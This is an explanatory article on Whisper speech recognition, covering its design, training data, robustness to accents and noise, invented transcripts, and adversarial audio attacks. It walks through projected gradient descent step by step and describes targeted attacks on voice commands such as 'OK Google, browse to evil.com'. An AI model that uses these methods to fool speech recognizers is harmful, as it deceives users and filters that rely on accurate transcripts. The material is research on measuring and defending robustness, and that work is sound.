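# Natural-noise robustness and adversarial robustness in Whisper-style speech recognition

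## How does Whisper work, and what does robustness mean for it?

Whisper is a family of speech recognition models that OpenAI released in 2022. It transcribes speech in dozens of languages and tolerates poor recording conditions unusually well. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, mixed the chatter of a crowded pub into recordings of read English and found that Whisper made fewer errors in heavy noise than any of the 14 other models they tried. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, instead computed noise specifically to cause errors. They added it to clean recordings at a level that is hard to hear, and Whisper got a large share of the words wrong. The two findings are compatible, but understanding why requires knowing how the model works and what each test measures.

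### From sound wave to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, each giving the strength of the microphone signal at one instant. Whisper uses 16,000 samples per second and processes 30 seconds at a time, so its full input is 480,000 numbers.

A fixed calculation with no learned parameters first turns this list into a picture-like grid called a log-mel spectrogram. The software slides a 25-millisecond window along the wave in 10-millisecond steps and measures the sound's energy in each of 80 frequency bands at every position. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as human listeners judge pitch, so low frequencies get narrower bands than high ones. The software then takes the logarithm of the energies and rescales them. Thirty seconds of audio produces about 3,000 columns of 80 values each.

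The spectrogram then goes into the encoder, a Transformer, which is the type of neural network behind most current language models. Two small convolution layers first halve the number of columns, so each remaining position covers 20 milliseconds. The Transformer layers then compare all positions with one another and produce a list of numbers for each one, representing the sound there in its context.

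A second Transformer, the decoder, writes the transcript in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of more than 50,000. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the encoder's output and the tokens already written. The opening tokens specify which language the speech is in, whether to transcribe it or translate it into English, and whether to add timestamps. In the default setting that Olivier and Raj used, the software tracks five candidate transcripts at once and keeps the most probable.

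This makes Whisper a sequence-to-sequence model. The main alternative, a connectionist temporal classification (CTC) model, labels every short frame of audio and then merges repeated labels into text. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, point out that a CTC model predicts each label independently, so it learns no language model, while a decoder like Whisper's learns one from its transcripts. This helps with unclear audio, but it also means that one wrong token affects the prediction of every later token and that the model can produce fluent text with no basis in the recording. OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3* model card tentatively attributes such invented text to the model predicting a plausible next word while also transcribing the audio.

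The original models range from 39 million parameters ("tiny") to 1.55 billion ("large"). Later versions changed little in the design. Large-v3 uses 128 frequency bands instead of 80, and OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3-turbo* cuts the decoder from 32 layers to 4 for speed. Radford and colleagues chose a standard architecture to avoid confusing the effect of their data with the effect of a better model design.

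### Weak supervision

Whisper stands out for its training data. A typical academic dataset of the time held around 1,000 hours of speech with carefully checked transcripts, and a project that pooled seven such datasets reached 5,140 hours. Radford and colleagues collected 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet, and they accepted that many of those transcripts would be wrong. Training on transcripts that mostly match the audio, but that no one has verified for training, is called weak supervision.

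Whisper's developers accepted some errors in the transcripts, but they still filtered the data because they wanted varied audio with consistent text. Much of the text attached to online audio is the output of older speech recognizers, and a model trained on it learns to imitate their output. The developers wrote filters to detect signs of such text, such as a transcript all in capitals or one without any commas. They also excluded recordings as transcription examples when the spoken language did not match the written one. After training a first model, they manually inspected the large sources on which it made the most errors.

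OpenAI also left out noise augmentation, the common practice of adding artificial noise or echo to training audio, and relied on the variety of the recordings instead. Any noise tolerance in the first models therefore came from noise that happened to be in audio from the web. A revised version of the largest model did add SpecAugment, which blanks out parts of the spectrogram during training. Large-v3 departs further from the original method. OpenAI trained it on 1 million hours of weakly labelled audio and 4 million hours transcribed by large-v2. The original filters were meant to remove machine-made transcripts of this kind.

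During training, the model receives a recording $x$ and its transcript $y$, and the loss measures how improbable the model finds that transcript, token by token:

$$L(x, y) = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)$$

Training changes the model's weights to bring this number down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes $x$ to push it up.

### Counting errors and measuring noise

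The usual score for a transcript is the word error rate (WER). One aligns the model's output with a correct reference transcript, counts the substituted words $S$, the deleted words $D$ and the inserted words $I$, and divides by the number of words $N$ in the reference:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose the speaker says "please turn the kitchen lights off" and the model outputs "please turn a kitchen light". Two words are wrong and one is missing, so the WER is 3/6, or 50%. Inserted words also count as errors, so the WER can exceed 100%. If the speaker says "turn it off" and the model outputs "thank you for watching this video", there are three substitutions and three insertions for three reference words, so the WER is 6/3, or 200%.

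WER is a crude measure because it gives the same weight to writing "to" for "two" as to writing "except" for "accept", although only the second error reverses the meaning. It also counts harmless differences in style as errors, so Radford and colleagues standardize spelling and formatting before calculating it, which lowered WER by up to half on some datasets. WER degradation, which is the WER on the altered speech minus the WER on clean speech, isolates the harm that noise does.

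The strength of noise needs a scale too. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the size of the speech signal $x$ with the size of the added noise $\delta$, in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\lVert x \rVert_2}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_2$ is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared samples. A higher SNR means fainter noise, and because the scale is logarithmic, the steps are large:

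| SNR | Noise amplitude relative to speech | Noise energy relative to speech |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | equal | equal |
| 10 dB | about 1/3 | 1/10 |
| 20 dB | 1/10 | 1/100 |
| 30 dB | about 1/32 | 1/1,000 |
| 40 dB | 1/100 | 1/10,000 |

Whisper's advantage in pub noise appears below 10 dB. Olivier and Raj ran most of their attacks between 35 and 45 dB.

### Average case and worst case

Calling a speech recognizer robust can mean that it stays accurate under distribution shift (accents, microphones and topics unlike those in its training data), that it stays accurate when random noise covers the speech, or that it withstands a perturbation computed to make it fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) observed in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that speech research has mostly focused on everyday noise, because such noise is everywhere and recognizers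 still struggled with it.

Distribution shift and random noise both lead to an average. For distribution shift, one draws recordings from a new distribution $D'$ in place of the familiar one, $D$, and computes the expected loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D'}\,[L(x, y)]$$

For random noise, one draws the recording from $D$ and the noise $n$ from some noise distribution $\mathcal{N}$, such as pub chatter at a given SNR:

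$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D,\; n\sim \mathcal{N}}\,[L(x + n, y)]$$

The adversarial version has a maximum inside the average. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

For each recording, this counts only the single most damaging perturbation $\delta$ among all those no larger than the limit $\epsilon$.

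A model can have a low average loss over random noise and still have a high worst-case loss. If only a tiny fraction of the possible perturbations cause errors, random sampling will almost never find one, so the average stays low, but a single such perturbation is enough to make the maximum high. A low worst-case loss does not guarantee robustness to natural noise either. A model with a low worst-case loss at 40 dB is safe from all noise of that size or smaller, but pub noise at 10 dB has about 32 times the amplitude, so the guarantee does not cover it. Natural and adversarial robustness are therefore separate quantities, and experiments are needed to find out whether training for one improves the other.

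### What the attacker knows and wants

An attacker needs information about the model to search for the maximum. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, which show how the loss responds to small changes in the input. Anyone can attack Whisper this way because OpenAI published its weights.

A transfer attack requires less access to the target model. The attacker computes the perturbation on a model that is open to inspection and then uses it on another that is not. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) studies a common case in which a company trains a public Whisper model further on its own recordings and keeps the result private. The attacker works only on the public original and never queries the private model. Success depends on how far the two models share weaknesses.

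Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack only has to make the transcript wrong, while a targeted attack has to produce a sentence the attacker chose. Olivier and Raj used "OK Google, browse to evil.com" as their target and counted an attack as successful only if Whisper transcribed that sentence without any error. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, considered untargeted attacks on speech mostly uninteresting because an attacker gains little by turning "sentence" into "sentense". This objection applies less to attacks that make half the words in a transcript wrong, which is enough to spoil captions or get speech past an automatic filter.

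An attacker usually computes a new perturbation for each recording. A universal attack uses one perturbation for many recordings, so the attacker has to maximize the average loss across them instead of the loss on each one, which is harder. Olivier and Raj fitted a universal perturbation on 70 sentences to make Whisper misidentify the language being spoken. Nearly all of these attacks, of both kinds, alter the digital file directly. Playing the sound through a loudspeaker into a microphone adds echo and distortion that can destroy a delicate perturbation.

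### Projected gradient descent, step by step

Nobody can compute the maximum over 480,000 dimensions exactly, but projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. The untargeted, white-box version works as follows.

1. Fix the size limit. For an SNR of 40 dB, $\epsilon$ is 1/100 of the norm of the recording. Start with $\delta$ at zero, or at a random point within the limit.
2. Feed $x + \delta$ through the spectrogram, the encoder and the decoder, and compute the loss on the correct transcript $y$.
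3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to $\delta$. This gives one number per audio sample: how fast the loss would rise if that sample rose a little.
4. Move $\delta$ a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
5. If $\delta$ now exceeds the limit, pull it back. With the Euclidean norm, this means scaling the whole perturbation down until its norm is $\epsilon$.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

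Many experiments use the maximum norm instead, which limits the largest change to any single sample. In that version every sample moves up or down by the same amount $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ cuts off any change beyond $\pm\epsilon$:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L(x + \delta_t, y)\big)$$

Olivier and Raj used 200 rounds with a step size of a tenth of $\epsilon$, which took about two minutes per utterance on one GPU for Whisper medium (769 million parameters). A targeted attack lowers the loss on the chosen sentence instead of raising it on the correct one, but that alone is rarely enough for speech. Carlini and Wagner's method starts with a loose limit on the perturbation's size and tightens it each time the model outputs the chosen sentence.

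PGD searches for a perturbation that causes errors, but it may miss the worst one. A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable, but a failed one doesn't rule out a better attack, so the model's true robustness may be lower than PGD measures. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several small images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, which suggests that other gradient-based methods would not do much better. They tested image classifiers with ten classes, so the result may not carry over to Whisper, which outputs a long sequence of tokens from a large vocabulary.

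### "Hard to hear" is an assumption

The size of the perturbation is limited because an attack is only interesting if a listener would still take the recording for ordinary speech. SNR is a rough proxy for this because it gives one number for a whole clip, and noise that is inaudible under a loud vowel can be easy to hear in the pause after it.

Carlini and Wagner reported an average distortion of −31 dB, measured by comparing the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the speech. They likened this to the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. They acknowledged that the measure might be imperfect but expected small enough perturbations to be inaudible. A year later, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, acknowledged that people could hear those perturbations.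 They turned to auditory masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, and placed the perturbation where the speech would cover it. In the final stage of their attack, they removed the limit on the perturbation's size. SNR can therefore be a misleading measure of audibility, because people may hear a faint perturbation but not a stronger one.

Listening tests are the better evidence, provided one checks what task the listeners were given. *Dompteur* (2021) treats SNR over short segments as only a rough guide and adds a study in which people rank the sound quality of attacked recordings. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), people transcribed attacked audio with a WER of 5.47%, which shows that the words remained intelligible but not whether anyone noticed the tampering. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) claims only that its noise is harmless to normal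 use, and compares it to the noise of a café or a street. The phrase "nearly imperceptible" has no fixed meaning either. Nafez and colleagues apply it to a limit of 27 dB, which allows about four and a half times the amplitude of noise at 40 dB.

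## How much did web-scale training help with accents, noise and new domains?

By the early 2020s, speech recognizers did far better on LibriSpeech, their standard test, than in ordinary use. LibriSpeech is a collection of about 960 hours of people reading audiobooks. Baidu's Deep Speech 2 matched human accuracy on LibriSpeech's clean recordings in 2015, with a WER of 5.3%, and by 2021 the best model was down to 1.4%. On other recordings, models trained on LibriSpeech still made about twice as many errors as a person. Radford and colleagues suspect that this is because the models had trained on hundreds of hours of LibriSpeech and could exploit patterns found only there, while a person transcribes it without having practised on that collection.

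OpenAI tested Whisper "zero-shot", on datasets whose training recordings it had not used. Web-scale training helped a great deal on this test, although how much depends on which older model Whisper is compared with.

### What the 680,000 hours contained

Whisper's training data consists of roughly 438,000 hours of English speech with transcripts, about 117,000 hours of transcribed speech in 96 other languages, and about 125,000 hours of foreign speech paired with English translations, for a total of about 680,000 hours. The developers cut the recordings into 30-second pieces and paired each piece with the text that fell within it. They kept only about a tenth of the pieces without speech, and trained the model to output a "no speech" marker for those.

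Automatic filtering at this scale leaves errors that are found only later. Most of the 9,000 hours labelled as Welsh speech with English translations was English speech with English captions, which the language detector had misidentified. This made the dataset appear to have more translated speech for Welsh than for French or Spanish. Many transcripts also gave the speaker's name, so early models guessed at names and almost always got them wrong. The developers fixed this by briefly training the model further on transcripts without names.

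A model that makes many passes over a small dataset can memorize it, and augmentation helps prevent this by adding artificial variation. Whisper made only two or three passes over its data, so its developers saw little need for augmentation.

Whisper's headline results come from Large V2, the revised version of the largest model, so they can't show on their own how well Whisper does without augmentation. Large V2 trained for 2.5 times as many passes over the data and used three forms of regularization: SpecAugment, skipping random layers during training, and varying how words split into tokens. These changes made almost no difference in English. Whisper already had its advantage without augmentation, since the original large model has an average WER of 12.9% over the 13 test sets in the next comparison, and Large V2 has 12.8%.

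### The same score on audiobooks, half the errors elsewhere

Effective robustness is how much better a model does on other datasets than its score on a reference dataset predicts. The simplest way to see it is to take two models with the same reference score and compare them on other datasets. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper Large V2 with wav2vec 2.0 Large, which learns first from unlabelled audio and then from LibriSpeech transcripts. Both get 2.7% of the words wrong on LibriSpeech's clean test set.

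| Test set | Kind of speech | wav2vec 2.0 Large WER | Whisper Large V2 WER | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech clean | audiobooks | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Common Voice | volunteers with varied accents reading sentences | 29.9% | 9.0% | 69.9% |
| CORAAL | interviews in African American English | 35.6% | 16.2% | 54.5% |
| CHiME-6 | dinner parties, microphones worn by the guests | 65.8% | 25.5% | 61.2% |
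| AMI, headset | meetings, one microphone per speaker | 37.0% | 16.9% | 54.3% |
| AMI, distant | the same meetings, a single distant microphone | 67.6% | 36.4% | 46.2% |
| Switchboard | telephone conversations | 28.3% | 13.8% | 51.2% |
| Average of 13 sets, without LibriSpeech clean | | 29.3% | 12.8% | 55.2% |

The 55.2% is the mean of the 13 separate reductions. Whisper does better on every kind of speech in the table, so the result is unlikely to come from a chance match between the web data and one test set. Even the smallest Whisper model, with 39 million parameters and a mediocre 6.7% word error rate on LibriSpeech, does about as well on the other datasets as the best model trained on LibriSpeech.

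Still, wav2vec 2.0 Large is a fairly weak baseline. The strongest LibriSpeech-trained model that Radford and colleagues tested, another version of wav2vec 2.0, has an average word error rate of 23.0% on the same 13 sets, so Whisper's reduction relative to that model is about 44%. OpenAI's standardization of spelling and formatting also favours Whisper somewhat on Switchboard and two other sets, compared with an independent standardizer.

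One of NVIDIA's models, a CTC model trained on a mixture of existing speech datasets, averages a 12.0% word error rate on the 13 sets, slightly better than Whisper. The mixture probably includes the training portions of several of the test sets, which would give NVIDIA's model an advantage. Its lead is largest on the two sets of telephone conversations, CallHome (11.3% against 17.6%) and Switchboard (8.2% against 13.8%), and it also does better on the CORAAL interviews (13.5% against 16.2%). Whisper does better on the dinner parties (25.5% against 30.5%) and with the distant microphone (36.4% against 39.9%). It also does better on all seven collections of long recordings, such as earnings calls and podcasts.

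Radford and colleagues suspect that part of Whisper's robustness comes from its decoder, which works as a language model. wav2vec 2.0 Large ran without a language model, so the two systems differ in both training data and design. NVIDIA's CTC model also lacks a text-generating decoder, but it comes close to Whisper. Varied training data therefore seems to account for much of the gain, although possible overlap with the test sets makes this evidence less reliable.

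The evidence on accents is more mixed than the Common Voice row suggests. VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, has a separate set of accented English. On the main English set, the word error rate falls from 11.6% for the tiny model to 7.0% for Large V2, which is 40 times larger. On the accented set, it falls only from 18.8% to 18.6%. Errors in the reference transcripts may partly explain this small change, but these results don't support the idea that scale alone fixes accent errors.

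Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with professional transcription services on 25 recordings of broadcasts, phone calls and meetings. The four services that used only people were less than one percentage point better than Whisper, and a service that combined people with software was 1.15 points better. The sample is small, but the results suggest that much of Whisper's remaining error in English comes from speech that is hard for anyone to make out.

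### Noise in the pub

New accents and new microphones change many things about a recording at once. To test noise alone, Radford and colleagues added either white noise (a steady hiss) or the pub noise described earlier to LibriSpeech's clean recordings. They compared Whisper with 14 other models. Twelve had been pre-trained on LibriSpeech, fine-tuned on it or both, and the other two were NVIDIA models trained on mixtures that included it.

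At 40 dB, where the noise is very faint, many of these models beat Whisper, as expected, because they trained on the same kind of recordings. Every model gets worse as the noise gets louder, but the LibriSpeech-trained models get worse faster, and in pub noise below 10 dB Whisper beats all 14. The NVIDIA models are the best under faint noise, and their accuracy drops later. The second-best model under faint noise, which trained only on LibriSpeech, loses accuracy especially quickly.

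Whisper's advantage is clearer for pub noise than for white noise. A likely reason is that web recordings contain plenty of background chatter and little pure hiss, so pub noise is closer to Whisper's training data. If so, its noise tolerance depends partly on having been trained on similar noise. The test covers only one collection of carefully read speech and two kinds of noise, with no echo and no speakers raising their voices to be heard.

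### Quantity or variety?

Whisper was trained on far more data than earlier models, and that data was far more varied. Radford and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of quantity by training medium-sized models on samples of the full dataset. Each sample should have roughly the same mix of speakers and recording conditions as the whole, so the samples differ mainly in their number of hours.

| Hours of training data | English WER (12 datasets) | WER in other languages (Fleurs) |
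|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

Varied training data is not enough on its own. The smallest sample contains roughly 2,200 hours of English from all over the web, but the model trained on it does no better than wav2vec 2.0 Large did with 960 hours of audiobook transcripts (a loose comparison, since the two averages cover slightly different datasets). Quadrupling the data cuts the English word error rate (WER) by more than half, but the gains then shrink quickly. Going from 54,486 hours to the full dataset multiplies the data by 12.5 and lowers the English WER by one percentage point.

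Radford and colleagues give two possible explanations for the slowing gains in English but do not decide between them. English recognition may be approaching the human limit, or the models may have been too small or trained too briefly to benefit from all the data. The gains in other languages also slow down but remain larger, at seven points for the last step.

OpenAI never released Whisper's training data, so for years nobody outside the company could investigate further. Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoASR*, publicly rebuilt the approach. They collected 3 million hours of English audio with transcripts from the public internet, filtered it to 1 million hours, and trained models with Whisper's architecture. Because they could change the data while keeping the architecture fixed, their experiments separate the causes better than OpenAI's did.

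They trained a 74-million-parameter model on different amounts of data. Increasing the data from about 50,000 to 1 million hours lowered the average WER by 2.1 points on short recordings and 0.6 on long ones. They kept the total amount of training constant, so the model with less data went through it more often. A model this small may not be able to make use of so much data, a caveat that also applies to Whisper, but both projects found that the English gains flatten after the first tens of thousands of hours.

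One experiment tested the effect of the data source by training the same 244-million-parameter model on either web audio or a mixture of academic datasets. With 113,000 hours of each, the web audio gave better results on short recordings and much better results on long ones, even though the academic mixture included the training portions of some of the test sets. The web-trained models also made fewer errors on CHiME-6 and CORAAL, which the mixture did not include, and showed effective robustness. After both models had processed 452,000 hours, or four passes through the academic data, the difference on short recordings shrank to 0.2 points.

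Transcript quality had a larger effect than the quantity or variety of the data. Ngo and colleagues found that many web transcripts repeat the same line, a common fault in machine-made captions. Removing those transcripts cut the hours by 40% and lowered the average WER of their smallest model from 37.2% to 22.7%. Also removing transcripts that differed too much from a machine transcript of the same audio lowered it to 20.7%, with less than half of the original hours left. They also trained models on YODAS, 190,000 hours of English from YouTube with a mix of human and automatic transcripts. These models were up to 2.7 points worse than those trained on the filtered data.

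Together, these experiments suggest that for English, the amount of training data matters most up to a few tens of thousands of hours. Beyond that, the source of the audio and how well the transcripts match it matter more.

### Later models

On 14 sets of short English recordings, the best large OLMoASR model has an average word error rate (WER) of 12.6%, compared with 12.1% for Whisper Large V2. An open project could therefore nearly reproduce Whisper's robustness with public audio, so that robustness doesn't depend on anything secret in OpenAI's data. The gap is wider in the hardest conditions, such as the CHiME-6 dinner party recordings, where OLMoASR has a WER of 29.4% and Large V2 has 25.5%.

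OpenAI's next model, large-v3, improved little on Large V2 in English despite its much larger training set. Ngo and colleagues measured an average word error rate of 11.7%, only 0.4 points lower. Large-v3 did better with the distant meeting microphone (34.2% against 36.4%) and on phone calls, but worse at the dinner parties (26.8% against 25.5%) and on the CORAAL interviews (18.7% against 16.2%). As of 2025, Whisper-style models still got more than a quarter of the words wrong in a noisy home and about a third wrong with a microphone across the room.

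Whisper nevertheless remains in wide use. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) argues that it is the model people use, whatever the leaderboards show, and that its faults spread because other developers train on its transcripts. *MOSEL* (2024), a collection of 950,000 hours of speech in the languages of the European Union, ran into this problem and had to flag text that Whisper had made up, including long strings of "Amen". But the faults don't always carry over in full. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites a finding that Distil-Whisper, a smaller model trained on Whisper's output, invents less text on long recordings than the original.

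### Languages and voices with less data

Whisper's robustness varies widely across languages. On Fleurs, a set of the same sentences read in 102 languages, Large V2 has a WER of 3.0% in Spanish, 4.2% in English and 5.4% in Polish. In Swahili it is 39.3%, and in Amharic, Bengali and Somali it is above 100%.

Differences in the amount of training data explain most of the variation in Whisper's word error rate between languages. Radford and colleagues found a squared correlation of 0.83 between the logarithm of the error rate and the logarithm of the hours of training data in each language. Their fitted line implies that the error rate halves each time the data grows 16-fold. Most languages had less than 1,000 hours. Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean do worse than the line predicts, perhaps because they have little in common with the Indo-European languages that dominate the data, or because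 the tokenizer suits their scripts badly. Training on many languages therefore did not remove the need for a lot of data in each one.

Within English, people whose speech is rare in the training data also get worse transcripts. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, tested Whisper and five commercial services on interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. All six had a WER 6 to 10 points higher for these speakers than for a control group. The gap remained when the researchers matched the groups for age, education, background noise and several other factors. They collected the transcripts in October 2023, so newer versions of the services may do better.

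### Text without speech

Whisper sometimes writes sentences nobody said, even without an adversarial attack. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short clips from interviews with people with and without aphasia through OpenAI's service in April 2023 and again in May. They looked for clips where the two runs differed and the transcript was longer than what the speaker had said, then checked these by hand. In one clip, the speaker mentions bread and peanut butter, and Whisper adds instructions for mixing softened butter in a large bowl.

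About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented text of this kind. In 38% of those cases the invented text was harmful because it described violence, made up names or illnesses, or imitated a video presenter. The true rate is probably higher, because the method misses any clip where Whisper invented the same text twice. Invented text was more common for speakers with aphasia, who pause for longer, than for speakers without it (1.7% against 1.2%). When the researchers ran the 187 affected clips again in December, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, 12 still produced invented text.

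Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable failures in five competing companies' services and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they counted failures only on those 187 clips, which they had selected because Whisper failed on them, so another recognizer could fail just as often on different clips. Newer evidence supports this possibility. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), whose name refers to whispered speech, tested recognizers on recordings that contain only noise. Baselines built on Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR wrote text for 25% to 29% of the files. The developers built the test set themselves, and their own system did best on it with 4.5%, so the exact figures should be read with some caution.

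Whisper invents text much more often on audio without speech than in interviews. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) tested large-v3 on more than 300,000 recordings of animals, machines, weather, artificial noise and silence, and the model produced words for 40.3% of them. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) measured 86.88% for the same model on a different set, which shows how much the rate depends on the sounds. The small model, which was trained on less data, failed less often on that second set, at 72.63%.

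The invented text shows where the training data came from. In experiments by Barański and colleagues, "thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of the invented text, and subtitle credits also appeared. Video captions often contain such phrases when nobody is talking. The small share of silent segments in the training data may have made this worse. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that the "no speech" marker alone does not reliably identify silence.

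Several repairs work fairly well against the text Whisper invents when given non-speech audio. *Calm-Whisper* reports more than 80% less of it, with no loss of accuracy on speech. Aparin and colleagues changed the activations inside large-v3's encoder while it was running, which cut the rate of invented text from 86.88% to 27.33% but slightly increased errors on real speech. The simplest repair is to remove non-speech before it reaches the model. Barański and colleagues took short clips that Whisper transcribes correctly and added up to 30 seconds of other sounds before or after the speech, which raised the WER to 104.8%. When a separate program removed the non-speech first, the WER fell to 8.0%. They call these "accidental" adversarial examples, since the speech was unchanged and nobody had computed the added sounds to fool the model.

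## What happens to Whisper when the noise is optimized against it?

Olivier and Raj measured how badly Whisper fails when the noise is computed to cause errors, unlike pub chatter and stray sounds, which cause them by accident. They attacked nine Whisper models: English-only (suffix ".en") and multilingual versions of tiny, base, small and medium, plus large, which has only a multilingual version. As a baseline, they also attacked a LibriSpeech-trained Transformer recognizer from the open-source toolkit SpeechBrain.

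Olivier and Raj attacked Whisper on 75 utterances, using untargeted, white-box PGD with 200 rounds. They also transcribed speech with white noise at 0 dB, where the noise has as much energy as the speech, and separately tested whether randomized smoothing weakens the attack.

The control is white noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, which is far louder than the perturbations. Random noise as faint as the attack, at 40 dB, reduces a recognizer's accuracy only slightly. The louder noise gives a sense of how much random noise it takes to match the damage of a faint attack.

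### The same damage with a ten-thousandth of the energy

The most important models for the comparison are SpeechBrain's, the two versions of Whisper small (244 million parameters), and Whisper large. The last two columns show how much each Whisper model reduces errors relative to SpeechBrain.

| Model | WER, white noise at 0 dB | WER, PGD at 40 dB | Fewer errors than SpeechBrain, white noise | Fewer errors than SpeechBrain, PGD |
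|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain Transformer | 89.1% | 63.2% | | |
| Whisper small.en | 46.1% | 53.9% | 48% | 15% |
| Whisper small | 52.0% | 61.5% | 42% | 3% |
| Whisper large | 32.6% | 34.1% | 63% | 46% |

Whisper large has a WER of 32.6% when unoptimized noise is as strong as the speech, and 34.1% when noise optimized with PGD has 1/10,000 of the speech's energy. Optimization therefore makes up for a 10,000-fold difference in energy, or a 100-fold difference in amplitude, by concentrating the noise where the model is most sensitive. The attack makes clean speech nearly as hard for Whisper as meetings recorded with a single distant microphone, one of the worst natural conditions in its tests.

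The 1.5-point difference between the two results means little. If each utterance has at most 20 words, the 75 utterances contain at most 1,500 words, and errors within an utterance are not independent. A different set of 75 sentences could easily move either figure by a few points. The conclusion would hold even if the attack did only half the damage, because it would still use a tiny fraction of the energy.

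The match between white noise at 0 dB and the attack at 40 dB is specific to Whisper large. The attack does more damage than the noise to Whisper small (61.5% against 52.0%) but less to SpeechBrain (63.2% against 89.1%). To match the attack, white noise would have to be louder than the speech for Whisper small and quieter than the speech for SpeechBrain. Training that improves tolerance of random noise without changing the response to attacks widens the gap between the attack's level and that of equally damaging white noise.

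The kind of random noise probably matters too. Whisper's advantage over other models was clearer in pub noise, so a control with pub noise could give a different gap.

### Did training on web audio help against attacks?

Olivier and Raj conclude that Whisper's robustness to unfamiliar recordings and random noise doesn't carry over to adversarial noise. The best evidence for this is the comparison between Whisper small and SpeechBrain. Whisper small makes 42% fewer errors than SpeechBrain in white noise but only 3% fewer in adversarial noise. For small.en, the reductions are 48% and 15%. If training on web audio had made Whisper more robust in general, its advantage should be similar in both tests.

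The conclusion looks weaker with Whisper large as the comparison instead. Whisper large makes 63% fewer errors than SpeechBrain in white noise and 46% fewer under attack, so it keeps most of its advantage.

Whisper large and small were trained on the same 680,000 hours of audio, so the difference between them comes from model size. Large makes 37% fewer errors than small in white noise and 45% fewer under attack. Model size seems to help about equally with both kinds of noise, while whatever separates Whisper small from SpeechBrain helps almost only with random noise. This supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's: training on web audio brought little adversarial robustness, but a larger model trained on the same audio had somewhat more.

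Within the Whisper family, both error rates fall as the models grow. One of the smallest models, tiny.en, does no better than SpeechBrain in white noise, although its training data included hundreds of thousands of hours of English from the web. Yet a Whisper model of that size does about as well on unfamiliar datasets as the best LibriSpeech-trained model. Varied data can evidently help a model handle new speakers and microphones without helping it handle loud white noise, which seems to require a larger model as well as varied data.

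Adding other languages to the training data also didn't help Whisper small in these tests. The English-only version was trained on about a third less audio than the multilingual one, but it had a lower WER both in white noise and under attack. A likely reason is that the multilingual version has to divide a small model's limited capacity among many languages.

The main weakness of this evidence is that SpeechBrain is the only baseline. It differs from Whisper in more than its training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data. A better experiment would train the same architecture on LibriSpeech and on web audio, then attack both models. OLMoASR's public data now makes this possible.

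The paper also reports the attack levels inconsistently. Its text gives 30 and 40 dB, while its results table gives 35 and 40 dB. A perturbation at 30 dB has about three times the energy of one at 35 dB, so the discrepancy matters for anyone who uses the results for the louder attack. It doesn't affect the central comparison, because the text and the table both list 40 dB.

### Louder attacks on newer models

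An attack can make Whisper get far more than a third of the words wrong. Nafez and colleagues attacked Whisper medium and large-v3-turbo on Common Voice recordings in three languages, allowing louder noise, down to an SNR of 27 dB. They describe the noise as a steady hiss that listeners may faintly hear in the pauses between words. Their version of PGD runs for 50 rounds and halves the step size whenever the loss has stopped rising for 10 rounds. The table also gives the character error rate (CER), which is calculated like the WER but with characters in place of words.

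| Model | Language | Clean WER | WER under attack | WER degradation | CER under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | Polish | 15.3% | 118.1% | 102.8 points | 83.2% |
| Whisper medium | Portuguese | 22.2% | 147.9% | 125.7 points | 86.7% |
| Whisper medium | Arabic | 38.4% | 164.2% | 125.8 points | 85.2% |
| Large-v3-turbo | Polish | 13.4% | 128.0% | 114.6 points | 78.8% |
| Large-v3-turbo | Portuguese | 16.9% | 158.6% | 141.7 points | 89.1% |
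| Large-v3-turbo | Arabic | 37.2% | 158.4% | 121.2 points | 79.7% |

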